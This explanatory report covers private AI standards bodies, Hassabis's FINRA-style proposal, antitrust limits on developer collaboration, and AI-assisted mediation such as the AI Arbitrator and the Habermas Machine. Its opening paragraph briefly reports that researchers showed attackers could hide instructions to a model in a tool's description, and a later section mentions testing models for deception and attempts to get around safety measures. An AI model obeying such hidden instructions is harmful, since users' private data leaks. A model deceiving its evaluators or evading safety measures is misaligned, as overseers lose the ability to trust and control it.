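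Security also lagged behind adoption in the protocol's early history. The protocol had no standard way for a tool on a remote server to check who was sending it a request until its maintainers added one in March 2025. Security researchers then showed that an attacker could hide instructions to the model in a tool's description. People whose private data leaked this way would have had no part in choosing the protocol. But some would have been customers of the companies that did, so Anthropic and the others had a commercial reason to fix such faults. People with no connection to these companies have less protection.

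A firm that follows a competitor's standard risks the competitor later changing it to suit itself. Anthropic reduced that risk by giving the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, which it set up within the Linux Foundation with OpenAI and the payments company Block. In the game, the transfer raises Firm 2's payoff from following. But it had less effect on who writes the protocol than on who owns it, because the existing maintainers kept their role.

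### How a voluntary standard acquires force

The National Fire Protection Association, a private American body, writes the National Electrical Code, a standard for safe wiring. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), the US Supreme Court noted that many state and local governments adopted the code as law with little or no change. Many insurers would not cover a building that broke it, testing laboratories normally refused to approve products that did not meet it, and many contractors would not use such products. A manufacturer could therefore hardly sell a product that the association had left out of the code, even though the association could not punish anyone.

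AI standards can become binding in the same ways, beginning with contracts. The South African carmakers that required their direct suppliers to meet ISO 14001 made a voluntary environmental standard compulsory for those firms. A bank can likewise require its software suppliers to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. This depends on the buyer's bargaining power. A small hospital can make such a demand of a local supplier, but it is unlikely to be able to impose terms on a frontier developer.

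Insurers can charge a company more, or refuse to cover it, if it ignores a standard. As with Underwriters Laboratories, this works best for common losses that the insurer must pay for and can learn from.

Governments can also impose a standard on suppliers through their own purchases. Companies that want to sell cloud computing to US federal agencies generally have to meet security requirements under the FedRAMP programme, although no statute imposes those requirements on the whole industry. Procurement could be particularly useful to a state that cannot test AI systems itself, because a ministry can ask for a certificate from abroad without employing anyone able to do the audit. But it then has to trust the foreign auditor, and the standard may not cover the harms that matter most in its country.

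Legislators give a standard more force when they cite it in law. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows a "harmonised" standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may choose another method but must then show that it is good enough, so most will probably prefer the standard.

This kind of force depends on the law that confers it. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 named ISO/IEC 42001 among the frameworks that could help a company defend itself if accused. The legislature replaced the Act before it took effect, so no company used that defence.

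A law can refer to industry practice more loosely. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to explain how they incorporate national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices" into their safety frameworks, but it does not make them adopt any particular practice. Since there are few frontier developers, the companies subject to this requirement largely form the consensus themselves.

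The safety frameworks that three states have now written into law began as voluntary documents. In its blueprint for federal legislation, the advocacy group ARI (2026) asks the government to go further and hold every framework to minimum standards, so developers would no longer decide how demanding their own rules are. In Britain, by contrast, the government's testing body, the AI Security Institute, offers in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to work with companies on practices that could later inform formal standards, but says it does not want to impose requirements.

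Finally, a court may use a standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care. In the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, a US appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible after two of its tugs lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios, so their crews had missed the weather warnings. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a whole trade may be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. On this reasoning, a developer that followed a weak industry standard could still be held liable after an accident. If it had ignored a good standard, it would find it hard to defend itself.

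### The Frontier Model Forum

In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' first joint body for safety practices. In their announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, they promised to work on technical evaluations and to build a public library of solutions to support industry standards.

According to Futurum Group's *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, and Anthropic Form AI Industry Group*, a company joining the Frontier Model Forum had to develop and deploy frontier models, as the Forum defined them, show a strong commitment to safety and contribute to joint work. These criteria brought together companies with relevant experience, but they excluded companies that only used AI and small developers that might one day compete with the founders.

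The Forum can publish advice but has no legal power to enforce it. Its members scored highest in the study of the White House commitments, but the Forum admits companies that already show a commitment to safety, so the scores may just reflect whom it admitted. xAI, the one major American developer outside the Forum in July 2026, had no obligation to follow its advice.

### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

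On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, called for a body with much more power. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he describes it as a partnership between government and industry, or a self-regulatory organisation, under federal oversight. A self-regulatory organisation is an industry-run body that writes and enforces rules for its members. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms.

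The body would choose benchmarks and update them regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever country it came from and whether or not its developer published the weights. Its developer would become a "Frontier Lab", and the body would encourage it to publish technical details of its models, protect its computer systems, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. Less capable models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

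At first, Frontier Labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, signs of deception, and attempts to get around safety measures. It would work with federal agencies and the US National Laboratories on national security. Once its tests had proved reliable, the law would change to require frontier models to pass them before being deployed in the United States. Developers would also have to work with the body on critical weaknesses found after release.

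Hassabis expects the tests to change about once a quarter to begin with. The body would write the first ones in consultation with the developers, then build up enough expertise to create tests that developers had not seen. That second step is important, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to answer them. Most of the money would probably come from industry, and the board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. (TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes a board with an independent majority, but Hassabis's essay does not promise one.)

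The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day. They had a reason to want predictable rules. Fears about cyberattacks had already led the US government to improvise regulation twice that summer, first over Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then over OpenAI's GPT-5.6, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) recounts. ARI complained in August that the administration was regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. Companies facing such intervention may well prefer even a strict standard if they can read it in advance.

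Hassabis and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both supported outside tests of models before release. Amodei wanted a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation, while Hassabis's plan would give that power to an industry-funded body.

Hassabis hoped that the prestige of being a Frontier Lab would persuade companies to take part during the voluntary stage. But much of that prestige comes from having built a powerful model, which a developer would still have if it refused to submit it. TechCentral points out that the plan also has no way to make Chinese developers cooperate. The United States could bar an untested Chinese model from its market, but people could still download the weights if the developer had published them.

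### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The White House considered a FINRA-style body in July and drafted an executive order. The order stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology publication The Information. Officials then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government stepped in further.

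OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that began with Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to proceed without government oversight. They tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

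In early December 2026 the authority was still a plan. None of the three companies had confirmed a launch, so reports of one were premature. Most public information about its design comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and parts of the design may have changed.

The authority would support outside tests before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already tests frontier models, but some members of the group doubted it had enough resources.

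The group had discussed possible leaders from both parties, including former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, founder of METR, was on its list of possible scientific advisers. Some people on the list had not heard from the group, 李 adds. Appointing Barnes would give the authority expertise, but it would also tie METR to a body that certifies evaluators.

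The six companies that signed the White House accord promised to have minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls by 31 January 2027, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

### How far the plan resembles FINRA

FINRA is private and funded by the brokerage industry, but its power comes from public law. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals against its penalties.

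| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | The planned Standards Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for almost all brokerage firms that deal with the public | Voluntary submission of models at first, compulsory later | Undecided; no law requires anyone to join |
| Power to punish | Fines, suspension and expulsion from the business | Eventually, no US deployment for a model that fails | Not set out |
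| Public supervision | The SEC | Federal oversight | None planned |
| Money | Industry | Mostly industry | Not announced |
| Board | Public members outnumber industry's | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not announced |

So far, the planned authority resembles FINRA in form but lacks the three features that make FINRA effective. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the authority's enforcement powers remain undefined. Members could give it some power by contract, for example by agreeing to pay fines or to let it publish their failures. It could also expel a member, but that company could keep selling its models, whereas a brokerage firm that FINRA expels generally has to stop trading with the public.

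FINRA can use a penalty as severe as expulsion partly because a public agency, the SEC, supervises it. In November 2024 a US appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The judges thought the Constitution probably does not allow a private body to put a firm out of business without that review. Congress would therefore probably have to put the AI authority under a public agency's supervision, as well as make membership compulsory.

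Even a faithful copy of FINRA might not suit AI. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out that no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret. A body with early access to every frontier model would regularly produce such secrets and become a target for spies. They also expect allied governments to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards.

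### Whether an evaluation deserves to be called a standard

The main arguments for leaving standards to private bodies are that developers know their systems best and can write standards faster. International standards commonly take about three years to write, while Hassabis wants new tests every quarter. A private standard can also spread across borders without a treaty, as the Model Context Protocol did. And because adoption is voluntary, a bad standard should lose users to a better one.

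These arguments are good for standards that connect products, where engineers can see whether something works. Even for these standards, the freedom to leave is worth less than it seems, because a firm that leaves on its own gets nothing in the matching game. Competition between safety standards could make matters worse, since developers might prefer the test that is easiest to pass.

The word "standard" is also open to objection, because it can make a safety evaluation look neutral, as if it settled a technical matter like the width of a plug. In the invented test of biological-weapons risk, for example, the limit of 30 marks was a judgement about acceptable danger. If an industry body adopted the same limit, a government buyer or a judge might treat it as an engineering fact, even though there would be no more evidence for it than before.

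The state of the science makes this worse. Nguyen and colleagues, one of whom was the chief AI adviser at the US government's standards institute, write that frontier assessment has no settled science. They want any new body to admit that its early results are provisional. They also object that a body may measure only what companies and security agencies fear and ignore the public's concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. Hassabis's list of tests is open to this criticism, though he would reply that they cover the most severe dangers and that technologists should not settle the other questions alone.

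Nguyen and colleagues propose separating the writing of specifications from testing and funding the writing entirely from outside the industry, though companies could still pay for shared testing equipment. This arrangement would deal with the most obvious conflict of interest, but somebody would still have to decide how much risk is acceptable. They also recommend certifying a company's processes and its continuous monitoring, because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date. That is sensible, but it has the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, because a well-managed company can still release a dangerous model.

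### Smaller developers

A standard can exclude competitors even if its requirements are reasonable. A $5 million audit would cost a company with annual revenue of $10 billion 0.05 per cent of that revenue, but it would cost a company with revenue of $10 million half. Hassabis's exemption for less capable models would protect most small companies from such costs, but a small company that built a very capable model would have to pay for tests that its largest competitors had helped to write.

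The dispute behind *Allied Tube* shows that this worry is realistic. In 1980 the members of the National Fire Protection Association were due to vote on allowing plastic pipes for wiring in the electrical code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 new members and paid their costs to vote against the change, which lost by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court later held that the antitrust laws, which forbid companies to restrain competition unfairly, could apply to the steel company's conduct. The steel makers had claimed to be concerned about safety, and plastic pipes did raise some questions about toxic fumes in a fire, but a safety argument can be partly right and still serve mainly to keep out a competitor.

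李 reports that some people in the AI industry fear a similar result from the Standards Authority, particularly for open-source developers. The plan offers some reassurance, since neither Meta nor many open-source developers were likely to face the first round of assessments. But the authority would define the threshold for later rounds, and nobody had decided who could join and help set it.

Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the large American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reports that he accepts AI needs guardrails but asks who should write them and whom they would protect. The question is fair, though Gomez has an interest in the answer because he competes with the companies he criticises.

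### What antitrust law allows

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. Amodei argued in September 2026 that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, saw no need for one. OpenAI had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

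Some requests seem to have gone further than Amodei's. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would let them slow development together.

US officials have been sceptical of an antitrust exemption but fairly open to cooperation. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for both regulation and an antitrust exemption, because the combination could protect them from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law already allows for work on safety, and promised a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. His predecessor, Omeed Assefi, said in April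 that the division was monitoring collaboration between AI companies, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

The antitrust risk depends on what the companies discuss. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares AI safety with cybersecurity, where the two federal agencies said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of technical threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Developers can probably share reports of misuse or newly found weaknesses on the same basis. Agreements about technical standards, release dates or the pace of research are riskier because they can limit what each company sells and when.

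The Standards Authority would work much closer to that riskier end than the Frontier Model Forum does when it shares advice. Hassabis's proposal includes the option of coordinating a slowdown among leading developers. A federal agency could supervise such an agreement under a statute that permitted it. Three competitors that made the same agreement through their own private body would be in a much weaker legal position, even if the slowdown benefited the public.

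Companies currently have little official guidance on collaborating with competitors. According to *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary by aicentral, the federal government withdrew its general guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026. The Justice Department has since considered new guidance on AI safety. Companies can also ask the department whether it would object to a planned collaboration. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), contributors were still debating in November whether existing law was clear enough.

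Official approval would not remove all the risk, because private parties can also sue. Four consumers have accused Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI down, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark about a waiver. Public support for the same idea does not by itself prove an agreement, but the suit gives companies reason to be careful about what they say to each other and in public.

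Under the White House accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* suggests that this arrangement could work as the waiver Amodei wanted. The accord may make a federal prosecution less likely, but it is not a statute, and only Congress can create a new exemption that would bind a court in a private lawsuit.

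## Mediation by AI systems and the companies behind them

When no law or shared standard settles a dispute, the parties can go to court if there is one they trust and can afford. Otherwise they may ask a private third party for help. AI systems now do some of that third party's work, from summarising what each side wants to drafting a binding decision.

### Who controls the outcome

A facilitator helps people talk, for example by setting an agenda and keeping a record, but proposes no terms. A mediator may also suggest a deal or carry offers between the sides, and either side can refuse. An arbitrator's decision is binding because the sides agreed beforehand to obey it. *Re-Programming Peace* (Mathen and Sharma, 2025) defines mediation more loosely, as bringing in a neutral third party to support dialogue, which would include facilitation.

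Suppose a tenant stops paying rent because the heating is broken. A model that only summarises the two positions is facilitating, although it can still influence the result. If the summary opens with the unpaid rent and mentions the heating last, the tenant starts on the defensive. A model that proposes that the tenant pay 70 per cent of the arrears once the landlord has repaired the boiler is mediating. The tenant can say no, but 70 per cent will probably become the starting point for bargaining. If both sides have agreed to obey the model and it orders the tenant to pay 70 per cent, it is arbitrating. The tenant's agreement means less if the landlord put it in the small print of the lease.

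Some products fit none of these descriptions. In March 2026 the American Arbitration Association, a non-profit and the world's largest private provider of dispute resolution, launched a Resolution Simulator. One party uploads its documents and receives a simulated, non-binding decision (American Arbitration Association, 2026). The other party takes no part, so the process is not mediation. The result may still affect a settlement, because a company that expects to lose will offer more.

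### The developer and the organisation in charge

Disputants often use an AI model through an organization other than the company that trained it. The American Arbitration Association runs the AI Arbitrator, which uses OpenAI's models, according to a Verge article excerpted in Briefly's *All rise for JudgeGPT*. The association developed the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI business of the consultancy McKinsey, according to the law firm Akin Gump in Mondaq's *International Arbitration*. The association writes the procedural rules, and a human arbitrator signs the decision.

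OpenAI therefore supplies part of a dispute-resolution service but does not run the service. If the tool makes a mistake, the disputants would naturally complain to the association, which cannot retrain the model. OpenAI could change the model but knows nothing about the case. The arrangement could also create a conflict of interest, because the tool handles construction disputes and AI developers are now paying for a great deal of construction. A builder in dispute with a contractor on an OpenAI data centre would have good reason to question the use of OpenAI's model to draft the decision.

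Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine and ran the experiments with it. Business leaders sometimes act as go-betweens in person, but frontier developers have so far mostly supplied the technology and left others to handle the disputes.

### What made eBay's system work

Private companies were settling disputes online long before language models could draft a decision. In 1999, eBay let researchers led by Ethan Katsh at the University of Massachusetts try to mediate complaints between buyers and sellers. One mediator handled about 200 of them by email.

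eBay then brought in a start-up called SquareTrade. A buyer chose the problem from a list, such as goods that had never arrived, and said what would put it right. The seller answered through the same website, and many pairs settled at this stage without any human help. If they could not, they could pay a small fee for a human mediator. eBay later built a system of its own. Colin Rule, who ran it, has put its workload at up to 60 million disputes a year and said that software alone resolved about 90 per cent of them.

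The software was simple, and most disputes involved small sums and a few familiar problems. Much of the system's success came from eBay's control of the marketplace. eBay had a record of each sale, could suspend a seller, and later owned the payment company that held the money. Katsh and his colleagues described the parties as bargaining in the shadow of "eBay law", much as companies bargain with governments in the shadow of hierarchy. If buyer and seller still disagreed, eBay could go beyond mediation by deciding the claim and refunding the buyer.

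A system like this can replace small-claims court when going to court would cost more than the goods are worth. It is a poor guide to disputes where no company controls the money or can exclude a party that breaks an agreement.

### The AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association opened the AI Arbitrator in November 2025 to two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator could decide from documents alone. It has since added commercial disputes of the same kind. The developers trained the tool on more than 1,500 final decisions by arbitrators in the association's past construction cases. A case goes to ordinary arbitration unless both parties choose to use the tool.

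A case runs roughly as follows, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026) and the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026):

1. Each party submits its arguments, evidence and legal sources, and corrects the model's summaries of them.
2. The system picks a human arbitrator from the association's national list, and the parties may object.
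3. The model writes a summary of the whole case, including a timeline, and both parties comment on it.
4. The arbitrator reviews the summary and comments and settles the list of issues, and the model analyses each one.
5. The model drafts an award, which the arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and issues.

There is no hearing. The parties can correct the model's account of what they said, but they never see its analysis of the issues or its draft award. If the arbitrator accepts a bad argument from the draft, the losing party learns of it only once the decision is final.

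The association advertises cost savings of 35 to 45 per cent and decisions 20 to 25 per cent sooner. However, the tool had produced no awards by March 2026, partly because both parties had to agree to use it, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). The National Law Review attributes the savings to early testing. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026), the association estimated that the time would fall from 60–75 days to 30–45, a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent and about twice the advertised figure. In early December 2026 the association was still advertising savings without saying how many cases had been completed, and it had published no comparison of the tool's decisions with those of arbitrators working alone.

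Human review is the main safeguard, but an arbitrator who reads every document and works out the answer independently saves little time. Mostly checking the AI's draft saves more time but makes the arbitrator more likely to accept its mistakes. These are hard to correct later because American courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as bias or misconduct, and generally cannot examine the arbitrator's reasoning, as the law professor David Horton told Bloomberg Government.

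Courts and legislators have begun to consider how much of an arbitrator's decision AI may make. Quebec's Superior Court annulled an award because the arbitrator had improperly delegated the decision to AI. In California, a consumer accused an arbitrator of using ChatGPT to decide his case against the games company Valve, but a federal court dismissed the petition for lack of jurisdiction without ruling on the use of AI.

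A California law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, SB 574, forbids arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The association opposed the bill, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and an article in the Daily Journal predicted that it would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in the state. The association can argue that a person makes every decision, but the model analyses the issues first, and *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, notes that the law does not say where assistance ends and delegation begins. *California Becomes First US State To Legislate Limits On AI Use* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, leaves open whether consent, a narrow range of cases and human review will satisfy the courts. Horton also thinks that federal arbitration law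 might override an outright state ban.

### How the Habermas Machine finds a statement

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine looks for a statement that a group will endorse, but it cannot decide anything for the people who use it. The original paper appeared in *Science* in October 2024 and reported research with 5,734 participants. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and discusses its limits.

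Members of a small group each wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model then wrote a set of possible group statements (32, for example). A second model predicted, from each member's paragraph, how much that person would agree with each statement. The system turned these predictions into a ranking for each member, combined the rankings in a simulated election, and gave the group the statements that did best.

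The participants then ranked these statements themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to produce revised statements, which the group also ranked. Finally, each person chose between the original winner and the winning revision. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

The simulated election used the Schulze method, which compares the candidates two at a time. Suppose that two of five members rank three statements A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A, and one ranks them B, A, C. If the group counted only first choices, A and C would tie with two votes each and B would come last. In direct comparisons, however, B beats A by three votes to two and beats C by the same margin, so B wins. The method can therefore find a compromise that few people put first but most prefer to the alternative. (When A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, it compares the strength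 of the chains of victories.)

When the researchers removed parts of the system to see which mattered, they found that the simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity. The election also makes the system easier to inspect than an ordinary chatbot, because the rule for combining rankings is explicit and the designers could change it to give a minority more weight. The predictions that go into the election are harder to check.

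### What the experiment found

To compare the system with people, the researchers made one participant in each group the mediator and paid extra for good statements. The other members saw that person's statement beside the system's and preferred the system's about 56 per cent of the time. They also rated the system's statements as clearer, more informative and less biased. The system wrote its statements in seconds, while the human mediators took several minutes.

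A preference of 56 per cent is real but modest, since equally good statements would have scored 50. The human mediators were ordinary participants, so the result does not show that the machine is better than a professional mediator. Tessler and colleagues put more weight on its speed and the number of people it could serve.

Agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average after the exercise, equivalent to four people in 100 changing sides on an evenly split question (from 50–50 to 54–46). The revised statements received more approval than the original ones, even after the researchers accounted for participants' extra time and effort.

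The system's original statements weighted majority and minority opinions roughly in proportion to how many people held them, and its revised statements gave minority opinions more than their proportional share. This may help a group reach agreement, but someone in the majority could fairly object.

The same team reproduced the main findings with a representative sample of 200 people in the United Kingdom. No independent team seems to have replicated the experiment, although Google DeepMind published the questions and data.

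Some critics reject the aim of reaching agreement. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by the scholar Volpe that Habermas never thought discussion should be steered towards consensus, so a machine named after him that optimises for agreement may undermine free exchange. Optimising for agreement also carries a practical risk, because vague statements are easier to endorse than precise ones. The high ratings for informativeness suggest that the statements were not empty, but participants may still have agreed on the wording while disagreeing about what it required.

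The system also does not correct a group's factual errors. A sample description of the Habermas Machine in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) emphasises that the machine does not inform participants and assumes they are already informed. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that crime has doubled, the most popular statement may well include the mistake.

### Bargaining, compliance and armed parties

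The participants in the experiment had little at stake, so they had little reason to lie about what they wanted. Disputants usually have more at stake. A seller who would accept $60 has good reason to claim that $90 is the minimum, and a mediator will propose the wrong price if it believes the claim.

More intelligence cannot fully solve this problem. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each have private information about what a deal is worth to them, and it is uncertain whether a deal is worthwhile at all, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. Suppose the seller's lowest price and the buyer's highest are each equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A worthwhile deal exists half the time, but under the best possible procedure the two trade only if the buyer's limit exceeds the seller's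 by at least $25, which happens 28 per cent of the time. The procedure loses 7 of every 16 worthwhile deals, but because these are the least valuable, it still secures 84 per cent of the possible gains.

An AI mediator could do better if it learned the parties' true limits from their records or from careless remarks. But parties who expected this would guard their records more closely or refuse to use the mediator.

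The experiment also ended once the participants had chosen a statement, so it could not show whether people keep agreements that an AI system has drafted. Keeping an agreement is often the hardest part of ending a civil war, because rebels who disarm may have no protection if the government then attacks them. In a 1997 study of civil wars from 1940 to 1990, the political scientist Barbara Walter found that the parties almost always fought to the finish unless an outside power guaranteed their security, which better wording would not have done.

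### Tests with arguments and disputes

Lisa Argyle and colleagues paired up 1,574 Americans who disagreed about gun control and had a language model suggest politer wording for some of their messages. Senders could ignore the suggestions. They reported in 2023 that the conversations improved but that people's views on guns did not change. The study is evidence that AI can help facilitate a conversation, but it also shows that a better conversation need not bring people closer to agreement.

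*Robots in the Middle*, a 2024 paper, came closer to testing mediation between disputants. The researchers wrote 50 imaginary disputes and asked both language models and people what a mediator should do next. Evaluators who did not know which messages came from models rated the models' messages as good as or better than the human ones in 84 per cent of cases. Because the disputes were imaginary, messages that evaluators rated highly might still have annoyed real disputants.

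*Habermolt* (2026) addresses another limit of the Habermas Machine, which is that people still have to read the drafts, write replies and return as the discussion develops, however many opinions an AI mediator can process. The paper proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them. This would save time, but people who took no part may feel less bound by the result.

### AI-assisted dialogue in wars

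The United Nations has used AI to consult civilians during wars, mostly with software from Remesh, an American company. Participants answer an open question by typing on their phones, then vote on a sample of one another's answers. The software predicts how each participant would have voted on the rest, groups similar opinions and shows the organisers in real time which answers have wide support.

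In June 2020 the office of the UN envoy for Yemen used this method to consult more than 500 Yemenis about a ceasefire and the peace talks. The UN mission in Libya held several such dialogues in 2020 and 2021, with up to about 1,000 people at a time, while Libyan delegates negotiated over a new government and elections. UN staff chose the questions and interpreted the results. These were public consultations to support human mediators, not mediation by AI, because the participants were not negotiating with each other.

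The UN has described who took part and what they wanted, but nobody seems to have measured whether the dialogues reduced violence. The timing of the ceasefire that Libya's warring sides signed in October 2020 is not evidence that the software helped, because their officers negotiated it separately, after a military stalemate and under pressure from foreign governments. The elections planned for December 2021 did not take place.

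In a later project, between April and July 2024, the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of Israeli and Palestinian organisations, worked with researchers including Andrew Konya, a co-founder of Remesh. About 138 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, some of them from Gaza, answered questions and voted, and a language model helped turn their answers into joint statements. The final set included demands to world leaders, and each statement had the support of at least 84 per cent of the participants on each side.

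This result is more impressive than agreement among British volunteers, because the participants were living through a war. But they had already chosen to work for peace, and none of them commanded soldiers. The project shows that AI can help such people agree quickly on what to ask for. It does not show how the Israeli government or Hamas would have responded to the same process.

### The principles of CMI

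Professional peacemakers have begun to set limits on their use of these tools. CMI, a Finnish organisation founded by the former president Martti Ahtisaari, mediates in armed conflicts. Its *Principles for the responsible use of artificial intelligence in peacemaking* contains ten commitments for CMI's own work.

CMI promises to use AI only where it adds something to work that people lead, and never in place of meeting in person. Decisions and responsibility stay with people, and staff are to treat AI output as one input among many. The parties must understand how a tool works and what happens to their data, and they decide whether to use it. No use of AI may endanger lives, raise tensions or enable surveillance or manipulation. CMI also undertakes to include groups that digital sources represent poorly, adapt its tools to each conflict, avoid AI where a simpler method would do, share what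 it learns, and stop using a tool that no longer helps.

These principles would allow a consultation like the one in Yemen, and perhaps an AI system that drafts a joint statement for people to amend, but not one that decides where a border should run. Like the developers' early safety frameworks, they are an organisation's promises about its own conduct, and the document sets up no outside body to check them. They also contain few measurable tests. For example, CMI does not say what evidence would show that a tool had added value.

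### Whether an AI mediator can be neutral

A language model may seem more neutral than any person could be because it owns no land, belongs to no clan and is paid nothing extra if one side wins. Neutrality also requires that the company behind it have no stake in the dispute, that its training favour neither side, that it keep information confidential, that both sides be able to use it equally well, and that it not persuade people to accept terms they would otherwise refuse.

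The company's interests are sometimes obvious. Aron D'Souza, who had helped the investor Peter Thiel bring down the news site Gawker, launched Objection AI with Thiel's backing to judge disputed claims in the media. A journalist whose article came before it would have had good reason to doubt its neutrality, whatever model it used. Parmar (2026) reports in *The Peter Thiel Ally Who Helped Kill Gawker Wanted to Save Journalism* that the service's website later went offline. Because a private service like this can close without notice, it is a weak substitute for a public court.

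**Training.** A model trained on past decisions may reproduce their faults. The AI Arbitrator's training data came from one association's awards. Gorer (2026) points out in *AI Arbitration* that such data may be selective and that awards are often confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check them for bias. This will matter more as the association extends the tool to consumer and employment cases, which it expects to do eventually. Lawyers for workers already think employment arbitration favours employers.

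Some evidence also favours AI systems. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-5 a test that 61 American federal judges had taken, on which state's law applies after a road accident. Computertrends' *AI jako soudce* reports that GPT-5 applied the legally correct rule in every case, compared with 52 per cent for the judges. The model did not favour the more sympathetic party. However, GPT-4.1 scored only 50 per cent, so a disputant's chances may depend on which model the organisation has bought. Posner and Saran also think the judges' apparent weakness can be a strength, because a judge may depart from a strict rule to avoid an unjust result.

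**Confidentiality.** Mediators often speak to each side alone and learn things the other side must not hear, such as the lowest offer a party would accept. An AI mediator that holds both sides' secrets in one conversation might reveal them by accident, or make a proposal from which one side could infer the other's secrets. The company that runs the model may also keep a record of the conversation. In May 2025 an American court hearing newspapers' copyright suit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, even though the people in those conversations were not parties to the case.

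The law protects human mediators better than AI ones. About a dozen American states have adopted the Uniform Mediation Act, which generally keeps what people say in mediation out of court. The Act defines a mediator as "an individual", so it is unclear whether the protection would cover a conversation with a model alone. Confidentiality also matters in wartime mediation, where a leak could get somebody killed.

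**Access.** Only about a quarter of Yemenis had internet access when the UN consulted them by phone, and those who did were more likely to be young, urban and educated. Organisers can partly correct for this by deliberately recruiting people outside these groups. Language is another barrier because an AI mediator may misunderstand speakers of languages such as Kiswahili, which also gave the automated scorers trouble in the safety institutes' joint tests.

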